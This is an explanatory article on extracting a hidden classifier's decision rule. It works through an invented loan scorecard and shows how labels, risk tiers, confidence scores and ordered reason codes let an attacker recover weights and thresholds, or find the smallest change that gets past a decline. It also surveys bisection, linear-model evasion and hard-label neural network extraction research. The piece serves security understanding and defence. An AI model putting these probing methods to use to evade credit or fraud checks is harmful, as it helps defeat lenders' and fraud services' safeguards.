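# How a classifier's decision rule can be extracted from its explanations and reason codes, and how to limit it

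## What a decision service returns and what an attacker wants from it

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case, such as a loan application, a card payment or a post on a website, and assigns the case to one of a few categories. Companies often keep the function secret and return only its answers. In model extraction, someone submits inputs, records the answers and tries to build a copy of the function from them. The hidden classifier is the target, the copy is the surrogate, and a query is one submitted input together with everything the service returns for it. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that model extraction works on commercial services. The researchers extracted models that they had trained themselves on Amazon and BigML in place of a victim's.

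A decision service often returns much more than a category. *Interpret a Decline*, a help page from Socure, which sells identity and fraud checks to businesses, shows a sample reply. It contains the decision REJECT, a tag reading "High Risk", a fraud score of 0.94 and three codes, R201, R207 and I121. Codes starting with R mark risks that raised the score, and codes starting with I mark checks that passed or came out neutral. The business sets the score threshold and can look up the wording of every code in a catalogue. An outsider can learn something different about the decision rule from each of these items.

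### A loan scorecard

An invented lender can serve as the example. It looks at three features of each applicant: years in the present job (0 to 10, with anything longer counting as 10), months since the last missed payment (0 to 24, capped in the same way) and the percentage of available credit that the applicant leaves unused (0 to 100). From these it computes a score:

score = 6 × years in job + 3 × months since last missed payment + 1 × percentage of credit unused

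The multipliers 6, 3 and 1 are the weights, and scores run from 0 to 232. The lender declines cases that score below 120, sends those from 120 to 159 to a human reviewer, and approves those that score 160 or more. The thresholds are 120 and 160, and the action labels are decline, review and approve. A risk tier is a name for a band of scores. This lender's tiers are high risk below 120, medium risk from 120 to 159, and low risk from 160. They match its actions, but tiers and actions can differ. In Socure's system, for example, a watchlist match can lead to a REJECT even when no score looks high.

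The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the verdict changes. With three features, every possible applicant is a point in a box, and the boundary is two parallel planes through the box, one where the score reaches 120 and one where it reaches 160.

Applicant A has spent four years in her job, missed a payment eight months ago and leaves 40 per cent of her credit unused. Her score is 24 + 24 + 40 = 88, and the lender declines her.

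Real scorecards are a bit less smooth than the invented one. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes the usual construction. The developer divides each feature into categories and gives each category a value based on how common it is among people who defaulted compared with people who did not. The model multiplies that value by a fitted coefficient, so the points change in steps. Many newer models add up many small decision trees, which lets the effect of one feature depend on the others. The invented scorecard has no such interactions, which makes it an easier target than many real ones.

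### Reason codes, attributions and counterfactuals

A lender that turns someone down generally owes that person reasons, and these tend to arrive as reason codes: standard phrases, each naming a factor that counted against the case. McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, writing from the credit bureau Equifax, describe "points below maximum" as an industry-standard way of choosing them. For each feature, take the distance between the applicant's value and the best possible value, multiply it by the weight, and rank the results. Applicant A loses

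- 6 × (10 − 4) = 36 points on years in job,
- 3 × (24 − 8) = 48 points on the missed payment,
- 1 × (100 − 40) = 60 points on unused credit.

The losses add up to 144, the gap between her score of 88 and the maximum of 232. The invented lender reports the two largest losses in order, so her letter lists unused credit first and the missed payment second. Equifax reports the top four or five. The letter does not give the sizes of the losses. A code does not necessarily mean that the applicant did badly. myFICO's *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?* explains that people with very high scores still receive codes, generally where they fall just short of full points. On the invented scorecard, an applicant with values (10, 24, 95) scores 227 and still loses five points on unused credit.

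Using the maximum as the point of comparison can affect which reasons an applicant is given. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on US credit notices, requires no single method, but the two it describes compare the applicant with an average, either of all applicants or of those who only just passed. Suppose that the average applicant who just passes has values (8, 12, 76), for a score of 160. Compared with that person, A falls short by 24 points on years in job, 12 on the missed payment and 36 on unused credit. Her second reason is now years in job, although neither her file nor the scorecard has changed.

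Sudjianto and Burakov find the same effect in a simulation. An applicant with a recent serious delinquency was using 53 per cent of her revolving credit. When she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the delinquency was the largest factor. When she was compared with passing applicants who had similar payment histories and used 27 per cent on average, the largest factor was her use of revolving credit. The reference point on the scorecard is always the maximum, but here it can vary, and an attacker who guesses it wrong will misread the codes.

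Some lenders might also take the reason codes for a complicated model from a simpler stand-in. McBurnett and colleagues tested this approach by fitting a plain regression to the same data as an Equifax neural network. The two models disagreed on the reasons, or on their order, for 95 per cent of the consumers checked. Equifax has an interest in this result because the neural network is its own product, but the result suggests that codes from a stand-in can be poor evidence about the target model.

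An attribution lists how much each feature contributed to one prediction, so it keeps the sizes that reason codes drop. A's losses of 36, 48 and 60 are an attribution relative to the maximum. For models that do not simply add up points, a common choice is the Shapley value, which is the basis of the SHAP method. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is switched from a reference case's value to the applicant's, taken over all the orders in which the features could be switched one at a time. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) applies this to a declined card applicant, with a reference point inside the accepted region. The length of the credit history accounted for 59.5 per cent of the gap between the two, and the number of recent credit inquiries for about 31 per cent. Another widely used tool,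 LIME, fits a simple model to the target's behaviour around one case and reports that model's weights. A gradient is more direct, because it gives the rate at which the score changes with each feature, which on the scorecard is (6, 3, 1) for every applicant.

A counterfactual is a nearby input that would have received a different verdict. A is 32 points short of review. She would reach it with 72 per cent of her credit unused, or 19 months after the missed payment, or with ten years in her job. Which is nearest depends on the distance measure. Six more years in her job is the smallest change as a number, but it covers 60 per cent of that feature's range, while the change in unused credit covers only 32 per cent. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) defines an optimal counterfactual as the closest input with a different verdict under a distance fixed in advance,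 and much of the theory about these attacks assumes that the service returns an optimal counterfactual.

### What the attacker is after

Tramèr and colleagues list several motives for copying a model. A customer who pays per query may want a copy to use for free. Someone who wants to learn about the people in the training data may find this easier with a copy than through a remote service. A spammer or fraudster may want to learn how to evade detection. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sorts such motives into theft, where the attacker wants the copy itself, and reconnaissance, where the copy helps the attacker prepare a later attack.

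A thief wants a surrogate that gives correct answers. If the lender's rule wrongly declines some reliable borrowers, a surrogate that approves them still suits the thief. Someone on reconnaissance wants the surrogate to reproduce the rule's mistakes too, because the later attack will often use them. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) makes the same distinction between extraction for accuracy (agreement with the truth) and extraction for fidelity (agreement with the target).

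A more ambitious attacker might want the exact rule, including its weights, but nobody can recover it from verdicts alone. Doubling the scorecard's weights to 12, 6 and 2 and its thresholds to 240 and 320 leaves every applicant's verdict unchanged. Jagielski and colleagues note that neural networks have the same property, since one can scale up a neuron's incoming weights and scale down its outgoing weights without any visible effect. They aim instead for functional equivalence, meaning that surrogate and target agree on every possible input. If the lender also returns the score, A's first query is enough to distinguish the two scorecards, since the doubled one would return 176 instead of 88.

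The third goal is to know what to change in order to pass, which can take much less effort. A needs 32 points and a way to get them, honest or not. One correct fact about the boundary near her own case is enough. She does not need to know how the lender treats someone with ten years in the job and a spotless record. Overall measures of extraction capture this goal badly, because a surrogate that is wrong about 40 per cent of applicants may still be right about her.

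### Agreement on which inputs?

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which surrogate and target agree, and everything depends on which inputs one checks. Tramèr and colleagues use one formula on two different sets. For a target f, a surrogate f̂ and a set of inputs D, the error is

R(f, f̂) = (1/|D|) × Σ d(f(x), f̂(x)), summed over every x in D,

where d is 0 if the two agree on x and 1 if they do not. Fidelity is 1 − R. When D holds ordinary cases, like those in the training data, this gives the test error. When D holds inputs drawn evenly from everything the service accepts, it gives the uniform error.

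The two can differ widely. Suppose the lender also declines anyone with more than 90 per cent of credit unused, because it suspects that such accounts are dormant and may have been taken over by a fraudster, and that five real applicants in a thousand fall into this group. A surrogate that reproduces the scorecard perfectly but misses this extra rule agrees with the target on at least 99.5 per cent of real applicants. If applicants are instead drawn uniformly from all whole-number combinations of the three features, agreement falls to about 91 per cent, and among those the extra rule covers it is about 8 per cent. If A trusts this surrogate and raises her unused credit to 95 per cent, she expects a review at 143 points but gets another decline.

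Jagielski and colleagues measured a gap of this kind by training copies of a clothing-image classifier on the same labelled data, changing only the random elements of training. The copies agreed on 93.4 per cent of ordinary test images and on 60.2 per cent of uniformly random inputs. The second figure is harder to dismiss for a scorecard than for an image classifier, because no customer would send an image of random pixels, whereas most combinations of whole numbers in a scorecard are applications that somebody could file.

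An incomplete copy is especially easy to miss when the model is a decision tree, which sorts cases by a sequence of threshold questions. The attack of Khouna and colleagues divides the space of inputs piece by piece, and if it has to stop early, it leaves a provisional label on every piece it has not yet explored. The unfinished copy therefore gives an answer for every input, and someone who receives only the copy cannot tell which answers are guesses. In *SoK*, a survey of 25 studies that use explanations to attack models, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) prefer for this reason to test claims of full recovery on uniformly sampled inputs.

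Uniform sampling can't prove equivalence either. The scorecard accepts 11 × 25 × 101 = 27,775 different whole-number applications, and if the lender treated one of them differently, a random sample of 10,000 would miss it about seven times in ten. Asking about all 27,775 would provide proof. No check this simple is available for larger models. Jagielski and colleagues show that checking whether two neural networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known, even for someone who can read the weights of both.

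Any extraction result must also be judged by its query count, because price, patience or the risk of discovery limits how many queries an attacker can make. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines query efficiency as getting the most information from the fewest queries. A single request for a SHAP or LIME explanation may cause the service to run the target model many times. Oksuz and colleagues want researchers to report whether they are counting requests or model runs, and to show how fidelity grows with the number of queries as well as its final value.

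### What the explanation adds

An attack that uses explanations and reaches high fidelity does not thereby show that the explanations were to blame. The labels alone might have been enough. Oksuz and colleagues define marginal leakage as the difference between two runs of the same attack:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M is a measure of success for which higher is better, such as fidelity; A is the attacker; o is the ordinary output; e is the explanation; K is what the attacker already knows; and Q is the query budget. If 50 queries give 90 per cent fidelity when the service returns only action labels, and 96 per cent when it also returns reason codes, the leakage from the codes is six percentage points of fidelity. One can also measure leakage by holding fidelity fixed and counting the queries the codes save.

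The formula is very simple, but many studies don't provide the data to compute it, because they introduce the explanation together with a better optimiser or a smarter choice of queries. For example, Oksuz and colleagues cite an attack by Liu and colleagues on the privacy of training data, in which a version without explanations also improved substantially on older methods. *Cutpurse* (2026) is more careful. It uses the default LIME and SHAP settings of an earlier extraction attack and tests separately how much the attacker gains from the ranking of the features and from LIME's bin edges, the points at which LIME divides a numerical feature into ranges.

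### Five ways to get hold of an explanation

The obvious way for an attacker to get an explanation is to send the service a query and have it return one, as when A applies and receives her two codes. Oksuz and colleagues call this path target-released, and it is one of five they find in the literature.

On the attacker-derived path, the service returns no explanation and the attacker produces one, for instance by training a surrogate model and running SHAP on it. Switching off the explanation feature does not prevent this. In secondary disclosure, the attacker obtains an explanation that was given to someone else. A's decline letter might turn up in a data breach or on social media, where the attacker can read it without querying the lender. Privileged access covers quantities that only people who train, debug or own the model normally see. The last path is a released global artifact, such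 as a simplified version of the whole scorecard that the lender publishes to show how it decides. Limiting queries cannot undo that release.

The distinction between the paths matters mostly for defence. A lender that caps the number of applications per person limits the first path but does not stop an attacker from using a stolen letter.

### Why "black-box" says too little

Researchers usually call an attack black-box if the attacker cannot look inside the target. Suppose one version of the lender's service answers A with "decline", another answers "decline, 88", and a third answers "decline" and adds the gradient (6, 3, 1). All three are black-box because the weights stay on the lender's computer, even though the third version's answer reveals them. Oksuz and colleagues object that the label confuses what the attacker knows about the model with what the interface discloses, and that "white-box"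 would also be wrong because it implies access to the parameters. They want every study to state the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge of the model, the prediction output, how the attacker gets explanations, any outside data, and the query budget.

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels of prediction output, from only the label of the most likely category to the raw scores for every category. The same output can reveal different things about different models. On a smooth model, a confidence value gives the attacker an equation in the unknown weights. In a decision tree, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, all inputs that end in the same leaf share one confidence value, so that value can identify the path an input took.

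How much someone can learn about the model also depends on their access to it. Neither the business that calls Socure nor the person that business turns away can see inside the model, but the business sees the 0.94 score and the reason codes, and it can query the service again later. The person may get only a one-sentence explanation and one attempt.

### Attacks by the output they exploit

It is most useful to sort extraction attacks by the part of the reply they use. A rule statement, in the second row of the table, is a sentence that reveals part of the rule. Research has covered the rows unevenly. In the survey by Oksuz and colleagues, counterfactuals appear in eight of the 25 studies, and Shapley values and raw gradients in six each. The survey's list of signals does not include ordered reason codes, the form in which borrowers receive explanations.

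| Output exploited | What applicant A might receive | What it tells an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and tiers | "Declined", "high risk" | On which side of a threshold this input lies |
| Reason codes and rule statements | "1. Unused credit. 2. Missed payment." or "We decline scores below 120." | Which losses are largest, in order; or a piece of the rule itself |
| Attributions | Losses of 36, 48 and 60 points, or the gradient (6, 3, 1) | How strongly each feature moves the score |
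| Counterfactuals | "With 72 per cent of your credit unused, we would have reviewed your case." | A point on or near the decision boundary |

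## Finding the boundary from labels and risk tiers alone

To judge how much a reason code or an attribution reveals, we need to know how much an attacker can learn without it. This is the second term in the formula for marginal leakage, which covers the attack that uses only the ordinary output. That attack is already strong against a simple rule, and most versions of it use binary search, also called bisection.

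### Halving the distance to the boundary

Applicant A leaves 40 per cent of her credit unused, and the lender declines her. Suppose she can file test applications, and the same application with 100 per cent unused goes to review. The verdict changes somewhere between 40 and 100. She tries 70, the midpoint, and gets a decline, so the change lies between 70 and 100. She tries 85 and gets a review, so it lies between 70 and 85. After four more tries, at 77, 73, 71 and 72, she knows that 71 per cent means a decline and 72 per cent a review.

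Every answer halves the remaining interval, so narrowing an interval of length L to length ε takes log₂(L/ε) queries, rounded up. Here log₂(60) is about 5.9, which is why A needed six tries. If the lender accepted fractions, A could find the crossing to within a hundredth of a percentage point with seven more.

If she only wants to get past the automatic decline, she can stop here. But bisection needs two inputs with different verdicts, and it finds only one crossing between them. If the lender also declines everyone with more than 90 per cent unused, as in the variant above, A gets a decline at both 40 and 100 per cent. She might conclude that unused credit makes no difference, although anything from 72 to 90 per cent would have got her a review.

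### From distances to weights

A can run the same search on the other two features. If fractions were allowed, she would reach review with another 5.33 years in her job, another 10.67 months since the missed payment, or another 32 percentage points of unused credit. Each distance multiplied by its weight makes up the same shortfall, so the weights are inversely proportional to the distances:

1/5.33 : 1/10.67 : 1/32 = 6 : 3 : 1

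She can work out the whole line between decline and review from the ratios and one point on it. She doesn't need to know that the shortfall is 32 points, and she can't learn it, because a scorecard with doubled weights and thresholds would give the same distances.

The lender's form takes whole numbers, though, and then she gets only a range for each distance.

| Feature A changes | Last value with a decline | First value with a review | Distance to the line |
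|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job (now 4) | 9 | 10 | more than 5, at most 6 |
| Months since missed payment (now 8) | 18 | 19 | more than 10, at most 11 |
| Percentage of credit unused (now 40) | 71 | 72 | more than 31, at most 32 |

A year in the job therefore counts as much as between 31/6 and 32/5 percentage points of unused credit, or about 5.2 to 6.4. A month since the missed payment counts as much as about 2.8 to 3.2 points. This takes 17 queries: one for A's own case, one for the far end of each feature, and 13 for the three searches.

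The ranges are wide because a rounding error of up to one year matters a lot over a distance of only five or six. Comparing applicants further apart in years narrows the ranges. For example, if two applicants both missed a payment eight months ago, the one with no years in the job needs 96 per cent unused to reach review, and the one with ten years needs 36. Each crossing is uncertain by less than one percentage point, so ten years are worth between 59 and 61 points and the ratio lies between 5.9 and 6.1. Some uncertainty will always remain, but part of it is harmless. For example, a threshold of 119.5 gives the same verdicts on whole-number applications as one of 120.

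Real scorecards are harder to recover this way. If the points change in steps, bisection finds the edge of a step, and the distance to that edge is a poor basis for estimating a weight. If features interact, the three ratios describe the boundary near A and may be wrong for someone else.

### Several tiers on one score

The lender's two thresholds apply to the same score, which is why the planes at 120 and 160 are parallel. An applicant with ten years in the job and a missed payment eight months ago crosses the first plane at 36 per cent unused and the second at 76. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the unknown weights and T₁ and T₂ the unknown thresholds, the attacker now has two equations from one line of search:

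10w₁ + 8w₂ + 36w₃ = T₁

10w₁ + 8w₂ + 76w₃ = T₂

The second threshold is also unknown, so the first crossing of the approval plane only locates it. Each later crossing of that plane gives another equation for the weights. With eight years in the job instead of ten, approval starts at 88 per cent instead of 76. Two years therefore offset 12 percentage points, which gives the ratio of 6 again without using the decline line.

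Extra tiers also help the attacker because they put more lines through the box, so more searches cross one. With only the first line, the feature caps stop many searches before they reach it. A, for example, is 72 points short of approval, and no single feature can give her more than 60. The lines are sure to be parallel only if all tiers come from one score. If a watchlist match can force a rejection, or if a second model decides which cases go to review, the attacker will find different ratios at different lines.

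The review label helps an attacker even before any search, because it places the score between 120 and 159. A service that only accepts or declines would put its cut-off somewhere in that band, and its answers wouldn't show how close a case came. The band is 40 percentage points of unused credit wide, or 6.67 years or 13.33 months on the features measured in those units. The lender declines 14,771 of the 27,775 possible applications, reviews 8,714 and approves 4,290, so nearly one random application in three lands in the band and gives an attacker a starting point. Finer tiers narrow the band, and a service with 233 tiers, one for each possible score, would return the score itself.

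### Lowd and Meek's attack on linear classifiers

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) turned this kind of search into an algorithm with a guarantee. The attacker starts with one message that a spam filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can test any message but sees only the verdict. The filter is linear, meaning it compares a weighted sum of the message's features with a threshold.

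Carried over to the scorecard, with fractions allowed, the attack works as follows.

1. Start from a declined application and change its features one at a time to match an application that passed. At some point the verdict flips, and the feature changed last must carry weight. For A this happens as soon as she raises her years in the job from four to ten.
2. Bisect on that feature until the application sits just short of the line, at about 9.33 years, then step back by one year. The application is now one year's worth of points below the threshold.
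3. For each other feature, try larger and larger changes until the verdict flips, then bisect to find the exact amount. Two more months reach the line, as do six more percentage points of unused credit. Relative to a year, the weights are 1/2 and 1/6.

Moving close to the boundary first keeps the attacker's later searches short and less likely to hit a cap. If the inputs are whole numbers, however, rounding causes larger relative errors over short distances.

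Lowd and Meek prove that a number of queries polynomial in the size of the problem is enough to find every weight to within a factor of 1 + ε. The number of queries needed for one feature is logarithmic in 1/ε and in the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) restates the bound as O(log(1/ε) + size(c)), where size(c) reflects how large or small the weights can be. That expression fits the search for a single feature, but the algorithm runs one search per feature, so the total also grows in proportion to the number of features.

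The guarantee needs continuous features. With yes-or-no features, such as whether a word occurs in an email, the attacker cannot gradually adjust a value until the score reaches the threshold. A feature with a small weight changes the verdict only when the others add up to just below the threshold, and finding such a combination amounts to the subset-sum problem. Lowd and Meek show that deciding whether a feature can affect the verdict at all is NP-complete in this case.

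Lowd and Meek's attacker, however, mainly wants to get past the filter with little effort, which turns out to be easier than learning the weights. When features are yes-or-no and all take the same effort to change, the attacker can still find a passing message that needs at most twice as many changes as the best one. With continuous features, the easiest way past a linear rule is to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of effort. Caps can block this too, since A cannot reach approval through any one feature. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the approach to classifiers in which one of the two classes forms a convex region. It finds evasions that take close to the least effort, using polynomially many queries and without reconstructing the boundary.

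### Verdicts that earlier answers already imply

Some attackers cannot choose their queries. For example, someone who collects other people's approval and decline letters has only a fixed set of cases and verdicts. Otto and colleagues ask which other verdicts follow from such a set if the rule is linear.

Declined inputs are "No" points, and all others are "Yes" points. Many combinations of weights and threshold fit the known verdicts. For a new input x, one can find which of these combinations gives x the highest score relative to the threshold. If x does not pass even with that combination, its verdict must be No. This search is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

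Their Theorem 5 gives an equivalent test. The verdict on x must be No if there are numbers uᵢ ≥ 0, one for each known point xᵢ, such that

Σ uᵢ over No points − Σ uᵢ over Yes points = 1, and

Σ uᵢxᵢ over No points − Σ uᵢxᵢ over Yes points = x.

If every u on the Yes points is zero, x is a weighted average of No points, so it is also a No. Including the Yes points lets the test settle many more cases. Swapping the roles of Yes and No gives the test for a certain Yes.

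Suppose an attacker knows that the lender declined A, whose values are (4, 8, 40), and sent B, with (7, 16, 35), to review. The attacker can infer that the lender must also decline C, with (1, 0, 45). Setting u to 2 for A and 1 for B satisfies both conditions, since 2 − 1 = 1 and 2 × (4, 8, 40) − (7, 16, 35) = (1, 0, 45). A lies exactly halfway between B and C, so if B and C were both on the passing side of a flat boundary, A would be too. The scorecard is consistent with this, with 125 points for B and 51 for C.

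The attacker did not need to know that higher values are better, and C in fact leaves more credit unused than A. Someone who does know each feature's direction can add it to the linear program and settle more cases. However, the method assumes every answer is correct, so one wrong or deliberately altered verdict can make its conclusions false.

### Solving for the weights when the service returns probabilities

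Bisection is a roundabout way of measuring a score that many services simply gave out. All but one of the prediction services that Tramèr and colleagues reviewed in 2016 returned a confidence value with the label. For logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, that value is the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)),

where w holds the weights and β is a constant. Taking ln(p/(1 − p)) undoes the curve and leaves w·x + β, which is a linear equation in the unknowns. With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitably different queries are enough.

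Suppose the lender turned its score into a probability of repayment by setting w·x + β to (score − 120)/20. A would get a probability of 0.168, and ln(0.168/0.832) is −1.6. With one more year in her job she would get 0.214, for which the same formula gives −1.3, so the weight of a year on this scale is 0.3. One query for each of the other two features gives 0.15 for a month and 0.05 for a percentage point, and the constant can then be calculated. Four queries therefore recover the whole rule, whereas estimating it roughly from labels took 17.

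Tramèr and colleagues extracted all of their two-class logistic models this way, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per 1,000 queries, each attack cost less than ten cents. For neural networks and models with several classes, the equations have no direct solution, so the attacker has to fit the unknowns numerically. Copying a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Decision trees needed a different attack that uses confidence values to identify paths.

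The baseline for measuring leakage depends heavily on whether the attacker sees a score. If the lender already returns the score, an explanation can save an attacker at most three of the four queries. The same explanation may save far more queries when the lender otherwise returns only "decline".

### Choosing the next query

Lowd and Meek's method relies on the rule being linear. A more general approach is to train a surrogate model on the classifier's outputs so far and use it to choose the next query. This is active learning, which developers normally use to reduce labelling costs.

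Tramèr and colleagues split the query budget into rounds. In the first round, the attacker submits random inputs and trains a surrogate on the labels. In each later round, the attacker picks inputs close to the surrogate's decision boundary, where it is least certain, submits them to the target and trains again. A query well inside the declined region will probably return "decline", so the attacker learns very little from it. If Theorem 5 already implies the verdict on an input, the attacker learns nothing by submitting it.

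On the two-class linear models, this adaptive method needed an average of 827 queries to match the target on more than 99 per cent of tested inputs. Lowd and Meek's attack needed an average of about 2,050 to work well, some 50 times as many as equation solving. The adaptive method did better with few queries, but Lowd and Meek's attack was clearly more efficient once the attacker had enough queries for a line search on every feature. The adaptive method also worked when the service converted raw inputs into features, a step that defeats a line search along those features.

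For linear models with more than two classes, which Lowd and Meek's attack does not cover, adaptive training used 26,000 queries on average to exceed 99.9 per cent agreement with the target model. Equation solving reached the same or higher agreement with a hundredth as many queries. In these experiments, agreement was higher on ordinary test data than on uniformly drawn inputs, probably because ordinary cases tend to lie far from any boundary.

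### Recovering a neural network from its labels

None of these methods recovers the weights of a multilayer neural network from labels alone. Cryptographers have begun working on that problem in the last few years, calling it hard-label extraction. They mostly study ReLU networks, in which each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

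The attacks work by finding bends in the decision boundary, which a small addition to the scorecard can illustrate. Suppose the lender gave two extra points for every month beyond the twelfth since the last missed payment. This term behaves like one ReLU neuron, off below 12 months and on above. Along the decline line, one more month makes up for three percentage points of unused credit when the neuron is off and five when it is on, so the line bends at 12 months. Someone who sees only verdicts can find the bend by using bisection to locate the line in several places. In a larger network, every neuron can bend the decision boundary. The attacker collects many bends, sorts them by the neuron that caused them, and works out each neuron's weights up to scale and sign. The attacker then settles the sign, which determines on which side of the bend the neuron is on. Once the first layer is known,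 the attacker repeats the procedure for the second, and so on.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, proposed the first attack that can in theory produce a functionally equivalent copy of a network in this setting. They reported extracting a network with 100,000 parameters in several hours on one processor core. But the attack's running time grows exponentially, and it works only on limited kinds of network. Soon afterwards Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, presented an attack on deep networks and reported that its running time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons and layers.

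Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) qualify that claim in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, because a neuron that is always on produces no bend to find. The same would be true of the lender's two extra points if they counted from the first month instead of the thirteenth. In trained networks, they found neurons that switch so rarely that the number of queries needed to catch them switching grows exponentially with depth. Ignoring even one of these neurons causes errors in every later layer. They therefore infer the neurons' combined effect from bends in the next layer, which produces a copy that matches the target as long as those neurons stay on.

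Sorting the bends by neuron was another obstacle. Carlini and colleagues left this step out of their running times and acknowledged that a simple implementation would need weeks. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate each neuron's direction from a single bend and check which estimates are parallel. This took about a minute for 2,000 bends, compared with about 847 hours for the older method. They also extracted the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, in under 13 hours of computing, using about two billion queries.

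The first complete attack on ordinary trained networks, from first query to finished copy, came in September 2026. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) worked out the signs from bends already collected, without further queries. They attacked four networks, each with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on small images of digits or clothes. They recovered every neuron except those that were on for at most one per cent of random inputs. The copies agreed with their targets on 98.5 to 100 per cent of 100,000 random-noise inputs.

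These networks are tiny, with around 14,000 parameters each, and the attack used between 5 billion and 106 billion queries. At 1,000 queries a second, the shortest of the four attacks would take two months and the longest more than three years. At Google's 2016 price, the shortest would cost over 2.6 million dollars.

The attack also assumes that the attacker knows how many layers and neurons the network has. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to avoid this assumption by guessing a layer's width and checking the guess. If the guess is three too high, for example, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros. But this method needs the network's raw numerical outputs, so it does not yet apply to a service that returns only labels.

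A lender's application form would also hinder hard-label extraction, which requires inputs of arbitrary size and very fine precision. A form that accepts only whole months, up to a cap of 24, allows neither. In addition, many credit models are sums of decision trees, whose boundaries run in steps and lack the sloping pieces that these attacks measure.

An approximate copy of a neural network takes far fewer labels than an exact one. Tramèr and colleagues used an average of 108,200 labels per network, and their copies agreed with the originals on 99.2 per cent of test data and 98.2 per cent of uniformly random inputs. The networks they copied had only one hidden layer of 20 neurons. Choosing queries near the boundary worked hardly better than choosing them at random.

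## What reason codes and rule statements give away

Reason codes usually omit numbers, but their order still constrains the classifier's weights, and an attacker can search for the inputs at which that order changes.

### An ordered list as a set of inequalities

Applicant A's letter lists unused credit first and the missed payment second. She is 60 percentage points short of the best value on unused credit, 16 months short on the missed payment and six years short on her job. If she knows that the lender ranks features by points below the maximum, she can conclude that

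60w₃ ≥ 16w₂ ≥ 6w₁,

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights of a year, a month and a percentage point. The second inequality holds because years in the job did not make the list. A month is therefore worth at most 3.75 percentage points of unused credit, and a year at most ten. The true values are 3 and 6.

A list of k reasons from a model with n features gives n − 1 inequalities of this kind, because each reason outranks the next and the last one outranks every unlisted feature. One of the neural networks that McBurnett and colleagues describe has 30 inputs, so there are 657,720 possible ordered lists of four reasons, compared with two or three possible verdicts. Real letters carry much less information than they would if all these lists were equally likely, because a few common reasons probably account for most declines.

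The codes also help an attacker identify the inputs. A knows the three features because she filled in the form, but many lenders take most of their data from a credit file. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the reasons US lenders give under a credit scoring system must relate only to factors the system scored. Someone who collects enough letters can therefore list many of the inputs, although a feature that rarely lowers anyone's score by much may never appear. The wording can also be vague. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) quotes sample phrases from the US rules that range from "length of employment" to "poor credit performance with us", which could cover several inputs.

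### Searching for a change in the order

Where two reasons swap places, their losses are equal, so the inequality becomes an equation. A can look for that point by bisection, as she did for the change from decline to review. Suppose the lender sends reasons only with a decline and breaks ties in favour of unused credit. If A changes only her unused credit, she still loses 48 points on the missed payment and 36 on her job.

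| Percentage of credit unused | Points lost on it | Reasons, in order | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | Unused credit, missed payment | 88 | Decline |
| 52 | 48 | Unused credit, missed payment | 100 | Decline |
| 53 | 47 | Missed payment, unused credit | 101 | Decline |
| 64 | 36 | Missed payment, unused credit | 112 | Decline |
| 65 | 35 | Missed payment, years in job | 113 | Decline |
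| 72 | 28 | None | 120 | Review |

The two codes tie when unused credit is at 52 per cent. A shortfall of 48 percentage points there lowers the score as much as a shortfall of 16 months, so one month counts as much as three percentage points. Unused credit ties with years in the job at 64 per cent, just before it drops off the list. A shortfall of 36 percentage points then matches one of six years, so one year counts as much as six points. The score is still only 112, so A has learned both ratios without changing the verdict. The verdict changes to review at 72 per cent, which gives A the threshold.

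Each of the three searches covers 60 percentage points and would take about six queries on its own, but they can share some answers. A needs eight queries to find where the decision changes to review, counting her own case and the application with 100 per cent unused. One of the eight, at 70 per cent, returns a decline that lists the missed payment and years in the job, so both changes in the list must lie between 40 and 70. A query at 55 shows that one is below that point and the other above it. Each then takes four more queries to find, for a total of 17.

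The attack on labels alone also took 17 queries, because A needs one search per feature either way. With the codes, allowing for rounding, she knows that a year is worth between 5.83 and 6 percentage points and a month between 2.94 and 3. These ranges are six or seven times narrower than the ones she got from labels, because she knows exactly how many years and months she is short and has to round only the percentage. But better-chosen test applicants also narrowed the label-only ranges, so on this scorecard the codes add fairly little for an attacker who can already move applications across the line.

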